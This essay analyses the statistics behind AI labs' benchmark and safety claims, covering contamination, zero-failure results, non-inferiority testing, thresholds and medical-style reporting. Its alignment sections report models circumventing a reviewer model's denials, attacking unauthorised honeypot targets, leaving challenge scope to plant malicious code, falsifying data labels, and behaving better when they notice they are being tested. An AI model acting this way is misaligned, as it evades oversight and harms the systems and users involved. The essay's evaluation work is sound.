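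If a model does worse on questions that appeared after its training cutoff, it may have seen the earlier ones during training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) applied this test to forecasting questions and found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate when the outcome was settled before their cutoff. A model could have learned these outcomes from news reports without seeing the questions themselves. Contamination also widened the gap between cloud-hosted and locally run models, which fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on clean questions.

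If a model scores no lower on questions from after its training cutoff, that is weak evidence that the data were clean. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (*Test of Time*, 2025) gave eight models 1,643 mathematics and physics questions that an AI had written from dated research papers. The models scored 2.2 points higher on average on questions from after their cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models' results as independent although the models all answered the same questions.

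The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts. With papers from an earlier benchmark, three models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff. With 400 papers from the researchers' own set, it fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, no more than about one standard error. A separate experiment took 40 papers known to be in a model's training data and ranked training documents by their influence on each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the AI-written ones. Questions based on contaminated material can therefore show no sign of contamination.

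**Reworded questions.** Zhang and colleagues also reworded 400 programming problems while keeping the solutions the same. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their cutoff than on earlier ones, but there was no clear drop on the reworded problems. On multiple-choice questions about news events, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0. Memory of the exact wording could explain the 2.6-point difference. The remaining 5 points could come from knowledge of the older events, or from the questions about newer events being harder.

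### From 100% to 39% on software exploits

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Both test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The newer flaws became public after Astra's training data ended, so contamination could explain the 61-point drop, but the scores alone do not establish this.

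Contamination probably played some part. OpenAI supports its warning about old vulnerabilities with a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. But the two tests differ in other ways that could also lower the score.

The two tests are scored differently. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) built the older test from 41 known flaws and gave partial credit on a 16-step scale. OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any of them produced a complete exploit. On the newer set, it reports the rate of complete exploits, apparently averaged over attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.61⁵ = 92% of the time. If it always succeeded on 39% of the flaws and never on the rest, pooling would leave the score at 39%. The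 difference in scoring could therefore explain between 0 and about 53 points of the drop, not counting partial credit.

The newer tasks may also be harder because they require an exploit that works in official Chrome releases, whereas the older benchmark tests the browser's JavaScript engine outside a full production browser. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete exploit under the test's constraints. If five of them don't, Astra succeeded in 52% of its attempts at the other 15, and if ten don't, it succeeded in 78% of its attempts at the other ten.

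Treating each of the 20 flaws as one observation gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 21% to 60%. Chance in the selection of flaws therefore can't explain the whole drop, but it could make the drop considerably larger or smaller.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell even further, from 78.5% to either 5.5% or 11.5%, depending on the limits on its attempts. Sol may have seen the older flaws too, so its drop doesn't isolate contamination either. A model trained before those flaws became public would be a better control, because its drop would reflect only scoring, difficulty and chance. But it would probably be too weak to succeed on either set. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found that only one of eight publicly available models produced a complete exploit, and only for one flaw.

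OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by scoring both sets under the same rule and asking experts to rate their difficulty. Astra's lead over Sol on the newer set is better evidence of progress than its perfect score on the old one. Astra's high score on SRE-Bench is further evidence, since the benchmark's makers built it from private programs. However, its 262 tasks come from only 19 programs, according to the system card, so they may provide much less information than 262 unrelated tasks.

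### Contamination notes in the Claude Fable 5.1 card

Labs usually disclose contamination and faulty questions without estimating their effect on the score. In the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on ArXivMath without tools. The 49 problems come from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026, the month of the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic says that it hasn't checked for overlap and that some contamination "cannot be ruled out".

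The warning matters for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 86.73%, because the gap is just over two problems and a few leaked abstracts could account for it. MathArena collects new problems every month, so a later set would allow a comparison with less risk of leaks.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites and marked looked-up answers wrong, as it had for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the card, which lists the blocked sites, Claude Opus 5 reviewed every transcript. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without. Unless the tools hurt the score in other ways, any lookups that escaped the checks added at most about 4 points. Without tools, the model could not look up answers, though it could still have seen the questions in training.

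For the physics test CritPt, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements because of missing information, ambiguity or typing errors. It calls the result CritPT-Corrected to distinguish the scores from results on the original, with which they shouldn't be compared. Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how it identified the 31 problems. If a lab looks for faults mainly in questions its own model got wrong, the corrections will tend to raise that model's score more than its rivals' scores. Publishing results on both versions, along with the corrected problems, would let readers check for this.

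## Safety claims based on zero failures, null results and thresholds

For many safety claims, a lab hopes to report that its model never misbehaved, that it gave novices no significant help with dangerous work, or that its score stayed below a danger line. A small test can easily produce any of these results even if the risk is real, which gives the lab an incentive to test less. The incentive is the opposite when a lab wants to show that its model is better than a rival's, because chance can hide a real lead in a small test. Readers of a safety claim therefore have to ask how large a risk the test could have missed.

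### The alignment rows for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has six rows under "Alignment", none with a number of trials or a confidence interval. Lower is better in every row except "Impossible ExploitGym".

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Computer-use safety, with a second AI reviewing actions | 1.8% | 4.3% | – | – |
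| Circumvention | 0.00% | 0.29% | – | – |
| ExploitGym honeypot | 0.0% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Impossible ExploitGym | 100.0% | – | – | – |
| Hallucination | 4.2% | 12.2% | – | – |

OpenAI doesn't explain in the table what the 100% measures, and gives no other model's score for comparison.

The circumvention row apparently comes from a test that OpenAI describes in the system card. Each trial begins just after Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands, has blocked something the tested model tried to do. The model should stop or find a safer alternative. In the honeypot test, the model works on extremely hard hacking tasks, and OpenAI has planted an easier target in a nearby system that the model isn't authorized to attack.

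### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

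p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

This limit is one-sided, which suits a question about the worst case. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is a little higher, at about 3.7/n.

OpenAI would need about 1,030 independent trials (3/0.0029) for GPT-6 Astra's 0.00% to exclude its predecessor's rate of 0.29%. OpenAI doesn't give the number in its description of the test, but the 0.29% is a clue. If it is a simple proportion, it could come from as few as 339 trials with one failure, or from about 1,030 trials with three.

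If both models had about 345 trials, the upper limit on Astra's failure rate is 0.87%, three times GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate of 0.29%. A model with the same failure rate as Sol would have no failures 37% of the time. Running 1,030 trials of Astra without a failure would be enough to show an improvement only if Sol's true rate were exactly 0.29%, and that figure is an estimate. With equal numbers of trials, a significant difference requires at least six failures for Sol and none for Astra, as in McNemar's exact test. At a rate of 0.29%, six failures would take about 2,070 trials of each model.

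The system card contains much better evidence for the same claim. The 0.29% seems to count only the cases in which Sol exploited a badly configured Auto-review. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of trials, usually by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. Excluding a rate of 5% takes only 59 trials without an attempt. When OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, Sol's rate was 7.3% and Astra again made no attempts. Astra is therefore very likely better than Sol at respecting these denials, although the row in the launch table is weak evidence for this.

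The honeypot result is also too large to be chance. Five clean trials would exclude a rate of 48%. The conclusion is the same for the other two figures OpenAI gives for Sol in the system card, 55.4% at maximum effort and 59.6% in the updated version.

### Zeros from similar trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials. OpenAI says that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of honeypot cases, which implies at least about 400 trials. If those trials were independent, the upper limit on the attack rate would be 0.75% or less. But if they were 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, and Astra always behaved the same way on a given task, they would count as only 20 observations, and the upper limit would be 14%.

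A tester can see whether failures cluster in a few tasks only if some trials fail. A lab that reports zero failures therefore has to report the number of distinct situations it tested as well as the number of trials. A cautious reader can then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from each number.

The true failure rate can also be above zero when the reported rate rounds to 0.0%. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with and without a policy specifying when the model should ask for the user's approval. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without the policy and 0.3% with it. The true rate is probably low in both settings, and the difference is more likely due to chance than to the policy making Astra more disruptive.

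### Why the limit applies only to the situations tested

A hundred thousand trials without a failure in one environment would put a very low upper bound on the failure rate there, but that bound would not apply to other environments. OpenAI makes this point in the card, noting that the honeypot test covers two planted services in unusually difficult hacking challenges.

Outside testing shows that Astra's behaviour depends heavily on the situation. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 samples (12%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 15%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (95% Wilson interval about 0.1% to 1.4%).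 OpenAI's honeypot test, which also measures whether Astra attacks targets outside its task, found no such attacks.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. The upper limit on its falsification rate with that prompt is 0.015%, one of the lowest that any result in the card supports. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded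 that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### A comparison with failures on both sides

Both models had failures in OpenAI's most informative alignment result. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the final step with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73 at the severity level that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

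If no task was flagged for both models, the simple version of McNemar's test gives z = (73 − 34)/√107 = 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.0002. Any overlap would make the p-value smaller. Astra's 53% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%. The monitor could still be biased. Astra also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%.

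The monitor flagged neither model for behaviour at the top severity level, which requires a broader misaligned plan. The upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is about 1 in 18,000 tasks, so a product that handles millions of tasks could still have about 55 cases per million.

### "Not statistically significant" and non-inferiority

Labs also cite null results as evidence that safety hasn't declined. OpenAI says that a drop in Astra's safety score on hateful image prompts "is not statistically significant". Anthropic describes the factual accuracy of Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". In both cases, chance could explain the whole decline, but neither statement includes the largest decline consistent with the data.

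Suppose an old model gives unsafe answers to 3% of 300 harmful prompts and a new model to 5% of another 300. The 2-point rise has a standard error of 1.6 points and a p-value of 0.21. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 5.1, so the rate of unsafe answers might have more than doubled.

In medicine, researchers who want to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one use a non-inferiority test. Before the study, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The assumption they test is that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that it's safe. They reject the assumption only if the whole 95% interval for the worsening lies below the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the possible results look like this:

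| 95% interval for the rise in unsafe answers, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to 1.0 | Non-inferior |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | Significantly worse, but non-inferior |
| −1.1 to 5.1 | Inconclusive |
| 2.5 to 6.0 | Worse by more than the margin |

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models is smaller than a chosen margin in both directions. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. It suits a claim that two versions of a model behave alike. A safety claim doesn't need to rule out improvement, so a non-inferiority test is usually better for it.

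Statistics can't supply the margin, because it depends on how much harm is acceptable. A 2-point rise in rude answers may be tolerable where the same rise in help with weapons is not. A strict margin is also expensive. If two models are equally safe, with a rate p of unsafe answers, the number of prompts each needs for 80% power is

n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

If p is 3% and the margin is 2 points, this comes to about 1,140 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Giving both models the same prompts and pairing the results would usually reduce the number needed.

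The lab also has to choose which model to compare against. If the test allows each release to be up to 2 points worse than the last, the fifth release could be 10 points worse than the original model without any release failing. Comparing every release with the same older model prevents this drift.

Even a tight interval around zero can mislead if the test can't detect differences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer multiple-choice test of troubleshooting virology experiments. When the test's makers required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it allowed.

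### A trial of AI help for 153 biology novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with risky laboratory work also produced a null result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

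The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

| Outcome | Difference with AI, in points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Using a micropipette | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
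| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is significant, but the intervals are consistent with AI having helped substantially. For the main outcome, the interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

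The trial's designers expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.1. The trial excludes a difference that large, since the upper end of the interval for the difference is 6.9 points, but it does not exclude a ratio of 2.1. This is possible because the tasks were much harder than expected, and doubling a success rate of about 7% adds only about 7 points. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra people would succeed in these conditions, but the ratio may apply better to people with a different starting rate.

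The low success rates also left the trial with little power. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are informative because they are calculated for benefits of a chosen size rather than for the observed gap.

Judged as a non-inferiority trial, the study would pass on its main result if the largest acceptable effect were a tripling of the success rate, but the result would be inconclusive if the limit were a doubling. A trial with a starting rate of 6.6% would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had, to rule out a doubling with 80% power when AI makes no difference.

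Other results in the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). This result calls for some caution because attendance could depend on which group a person was in, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. More of the people with AI also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

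The main result was therefore "no significant difference", which doesn't show that AI is no help to novices. The result also doesn't establish what a 2026 model could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since models improve and people get better at using them. For example, four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

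### From a noisy score to a decision

Labs' safety frameworks tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds and usually define those thresholds in words. In an update before Astra's launch, OpenAI said a model reaches its "Critical" cybersecurity level if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A few clear successes can establish this ability, but its absence is much harder to show, since the model may have failed only because the testers didn't use the right tools or prompts.

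Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also sets thresholds for individual tests. For two long virology tasks, it considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology knowledge test, the threshold is the average expert score of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic had recently updated that test, which moved Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. The update reversed the order of the two models but didn't affect the decision, because both scored far above the threshold. A drop of 0.03 or 0.04 on the long virology task where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 would put it below the 0.80 threshold.

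A lab can compare either the score or the upper limit of the score's interval with such a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the standard error is 0.05. If the lab uses a one-sided 95% upper limit, it may declare a model below the threshold only if the model scores under about 0.72. The table gives the chance of that declaration under each rule.

| Model's true score | Rule based on the estimate | Rule based on the upper limit |
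|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 98% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 16% | 0.4% |

If a lab acts on the estimate, a model exactly at the threshold has an even chance of being cleared. Acting on the upper limit cuts that chance to 5% but causes many false alarms. A model with a true score of 0.75 would get extra safeguards three times out of four, and these have drawbacks, since classifiers, for example, can block harmless requests. The upper-limit rule also gives the lab a reason to test more, because if a larger test reduced the standard error to 0.02, a model with a true score of 0.75 would pass 80% of the time instead of 26%.

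Whether a lab compares the estimate or the upper limit with its threshold matters most when intervals are wide, as with METR's time horizons. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR first estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was wide, especially at the top, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail regularly. If a lab had set a threshold of 8 hours, the estimate would have been below it and the upper limit far above it. The two ends of the interval are about three and a half doublings apart, which is about two years of progress at METR's long-run estimate of one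 doubling every seven months. Comparisons between models are more certain because the models take many of the same tasks.

In the September card, Anthropic comes closer to the upper-limit rule in some areas than in others. The company says it can't be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 meets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons (significant help with known weapons), but treats the model as if it does. It judges that the model falls short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but still restricts access to some advanced biology.

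Anthropic was less cautious about influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. Those limitations cast as much doubt on a conclusion that the model is below the threshold as on a conclusion that it has crossed it. Under an upper-limit rule, Anthropic would treat the model as Tier 2 until a better test showed otherwise.

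### Judgement and many kinds of evidence

Labs reply that they don't decide these questions on any single score. Anthropic says it draws on automated tests, expert attempts to misuse the model, trials with human participants and outside assessments. A fixed rule can also be worse than judgement when the test is poor. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

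This is a reasonable defence, since several imperfect measures with different weaknesses can support a conclusion that none could support alone. But many of the other measures also use small samples. Anthropic's experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. No expert has rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert, but if ten experts had taken part, the upper limit on the share of experts who would give that rating would be 26%.

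In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two teams with plant disease specialists from the three with general microbiologists, and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. With only five teams, the specialists' teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. This weak null result makes the model look more dangerous, so small studies don't always favour the lab.

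A lab's judgement is easier to check if the lab says in advance what would change its mind. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, includes this as one of its items. Reed and colleagues, one of whom led the work on the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time, and gave the companies a chance to dispute the assessments.

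Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals, so each company could have improved its report by adopting what the others did.

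No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question or a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance. No company specified what result would have shown its conclusion about the model's capabilities to be wrong. Anthropic's newer card gives numerical marks for several tests, but exceeding one counts only as a reason for concern. Both virology scores were above 0.80, and Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the lower threshold.

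## What medical reporting standards would change

Drug companies, like AI labs, test their own products and profit from good results. Over the past 30 years, journals and regulators have come to expect researchers to publish their plans before a clinical trial and to account for every patient afterward.

### The CONSORT checklist

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a trial report should contain, first published in 1996 because poor reporting made many trials hard to judge. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current edition, which has 30 items and a flow diagram. Researchers should report when and where they registered the trial, how they chose its size and what they changed after it began. For each main outcome, they should give the number of participants analysed and the size of the effect, with a measure of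 precision such as a 95% confidence interval. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes neither the number of test items nor confidence intervals.

A review covering 16,604 trials compared journals that do and don't endorse the CONSORT reporting checklist. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of the 27 checklist items more completely. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect, and careful journals may be more likely to endorse the checklist. CONSORT covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item. A similar checklist for AI would expose weak comparisons but wouldn't fix them.

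### Registration and the primary outcome

A heart trial can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, each at several points in time. Researchers who choose the headline result afterwards have the same freedom as a lab that picks its best benchmarks from a long list. Public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, limit that freedom by recording a dated plan. The plan names a primary outcome, which the trial's main conclusion is based on, and secondary outcomes, which can add to that conclusion but not replace it.

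*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
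| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |
| Included a flow diagram of participants | 5 | 14 |

The fall in successes has a p-value of 0.0005. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half might have announced a success if they hadn't declared a primary outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin also rule out a switch to tougher comparisons as the cause of the fall, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods.

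Registration was introduced at the same time for every trial in the sample, so the study can't separate its effect from other changes around 2000, such as the spread of CONSORT or a shortage of effective new heart drugs. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before 2000, so researchers probably registered most of them partway through.

Differences in primary outcomes don't explain the fall in successful trials. The earlier trials more often used outcomes such as blood pressure, which are easier to improve than survival. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably accounts for part of such a steep fall, but these data don't show how much.

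Registries also help outsiders notice missing results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that 36% of completed trials posted results for 2007, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened its results database, compared with between 8.7% and 24.5% in earlier years. Most still posted none, although some of their results will have appeared in journals.

### Switched outcomes

A registered plan has little effect unless someone compares it with the final report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT.

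The 67 trial reports gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying that these were new. The researchers accepted any declared change, but 58 of the trials (87%) still needed a correction. They sent the journals a letter about each one, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

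COMPare doesn't show how often the switches made a treatment look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers could check. The figures for single journals also rest on few cases. The *BMJ*'s 25% for primary outcomes is one correct outcome out of four. Still, compliance is clearly possible, since trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly.

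A public promise by AI labs to follow a reporting standard would therefore achieve little without outside checks. The COMPare team took between one and seven hours to check each trial, a modest amount of work compared with running an agent benchmark.

### A plan for a model launch

Under rules like medicine's, a lab would publish a dated plan before testing the final model and name a primary benchmark for each headline claim. CONSORT lists four details to report about an outcome: what researchers measure, how they express it, how they combine the results and when they measure it. For a model, these would be the benchmark and its version, the definition of success (including how many attempts the model gets at each task), the method of averaging over trials, and the model version.

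The plan would also specify in advance the effort setting used for the primary score. OpenAI could still report the highest score at any setting as a secondary result.

These rules would strongly affect OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering. Claude models beat Astra on three of the six coding benchmarks, and the claim would have failed if OpenAI had chosen one of those three as its primary benchmark. With any of the other three, the confidence interval for Astra's lead would still have had to exclude zero.

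A lab could name a primary benchmark even if no single one represents software engineering. Clinical trials have the same problem, and they report many secondary results. The trials in COMPare planned an average of 1.4 primary outcomes and 12.2 secondary ones. OpenAI could keep all 40 rows and mark the one or two its headline depends on, or it could choose an outside tester's composite index in advance.

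Under medical reporting standards, a lab would publish the results of every test it had planned, including internal tests and those where its model did worse than the comparison model. It would label any results it added after writing the plan. To claim that safety hasn't declined, the lab would also state in the plan its non-inferiority margin, which is the largest decline that would still count as "no worse."

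The lab could still make changes, but it would have to log them with reasons. OpenAI had a good reason to retire the biology test in which the name of a setting gave away part of the answer. In a registered launch, that test would stay on the list with a note on why it was retired. Readers could also have used a log to see why scores in the Astra post changed after publication.

### Counting everyone

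Some patients in a trial stop taking the drug and others never start. Leaving these patients out of the analysis can make the groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with the treatment. In the Coronary Drug Project, one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, about 15% of the men who reliably took their placebo capsules died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who didn't. The placebo can't have caused this difference, so the reliable men must have been healthier or luckier.

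Researchers therefore usually keep every patient in their original group for the analysis, whatever happened next, which is known as intention to treat. CONSORT doesn't require this, but reports must define who is in each analysis and give reasons for losses and exclusions. The template diagram from CONSORT (2026) has a box for each stage of a trial, and most have an equivalent in a benchmark test.

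| Box in the trial diagram | Equivalent for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Assessed for eligibility | All items in the benchmark |
| Excluded, with reasons | Items the tester removed before running any model |
| Allocated to intervention | Trials the tester assigned to each model |
| Received the intervention | Trials the named model completed itself |
| Did not receive it, with reasons | Trials it refused or another model took over |
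| Lost to follow-up, with reasons | Trials that crashed and left no result |
| Analysed for primary outcome | Trials in the published score |

In a benchmark, a refusal is the closest equivalent to a patient in a drug trial not taking the drug. Suppose a new model's safeguards block 20 of 100 items. The model solves 72 of the other 80, and an older fallback model solves 10 of the 20 blocked items. With fewer safeguards, the new model would have solved 17 of those 20. A rival model attempts all 100 items and solves 84.

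| Treatment of the 20 blocked items | New model's score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | Success on requests that the safeguards allow |
| Count them as failures | 72% | What a customer gets from the new model alone |
| Let the older model answer | 82% | What a customer gets from the two models together |
| Test a version with fewer safeguards | 89% | What the underlying model can do |

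The new model scores above the rival's 84% under two of these rules and below it under the other two. The 90% covers only 80 of the items, so the tester would have to rescore the rival on those 80 before comparing the two models.

If we count every assigned trial, the right figure for a claim about a product is 82% if the product switches models automatically and 72% if it simply refuses. The 89% figure supports a claim about dangerous capabilities, since someone might steal the model or get around its safeguards.

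### How labs treated refusals and faulty tasks

OpenAI handled Claude's refusals in three ways in the Astra launch table. For HealthBench Professional, it let Claude Opus 5 answer when Claude Fable 5.1 refused. For ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, it substituted scores from Claude Mythos. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the three biology and chemistry tests that they mostly refused. One column therefore mixes scores for a pair of models, a less restricted model, and Fable alone.

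The omission on the biology and chemistry tests doesn't seem to favour OpenAI. If refusals had counted as failures, both Fable models would have scored below 50%, and Astra, at 60.3%, would have beaten them on LifeSciBench. But a biologist choosing a model would want to know that Fable refuses most of this work, and the table shows only a dash. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't cover Opus 5, which has a dash in the same three rows.

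Anthropic's comparison of the 5.1 models gave separate scores for the two versions. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release, reports that a footnote attributes Fable's 5.1-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to cybersecurity safeguards, which intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Given the number of trials Anthropic ran, the gap has a p-value of at most 0.04 for the 66 tasks tested. Most customers can buy only Fable, so its lower score applies to them.

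Fallback models complicate safety claims too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Those successes count against a safety claim about the Fable product, even though the newer model resisted.

Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with an older model answering the questions Fable 5 refused, and at 55.56% without the older model. These scores don't give the exact refusal rate. If both come from the same set of answers, the older model correctly answered 37.6% of all the questions. Fable 5 must then have refused between about 38% and 44% of the questions and answered between 89% and 100% of the rest correctly. Publishing the refusal rate would replace these ranges with exact figures.

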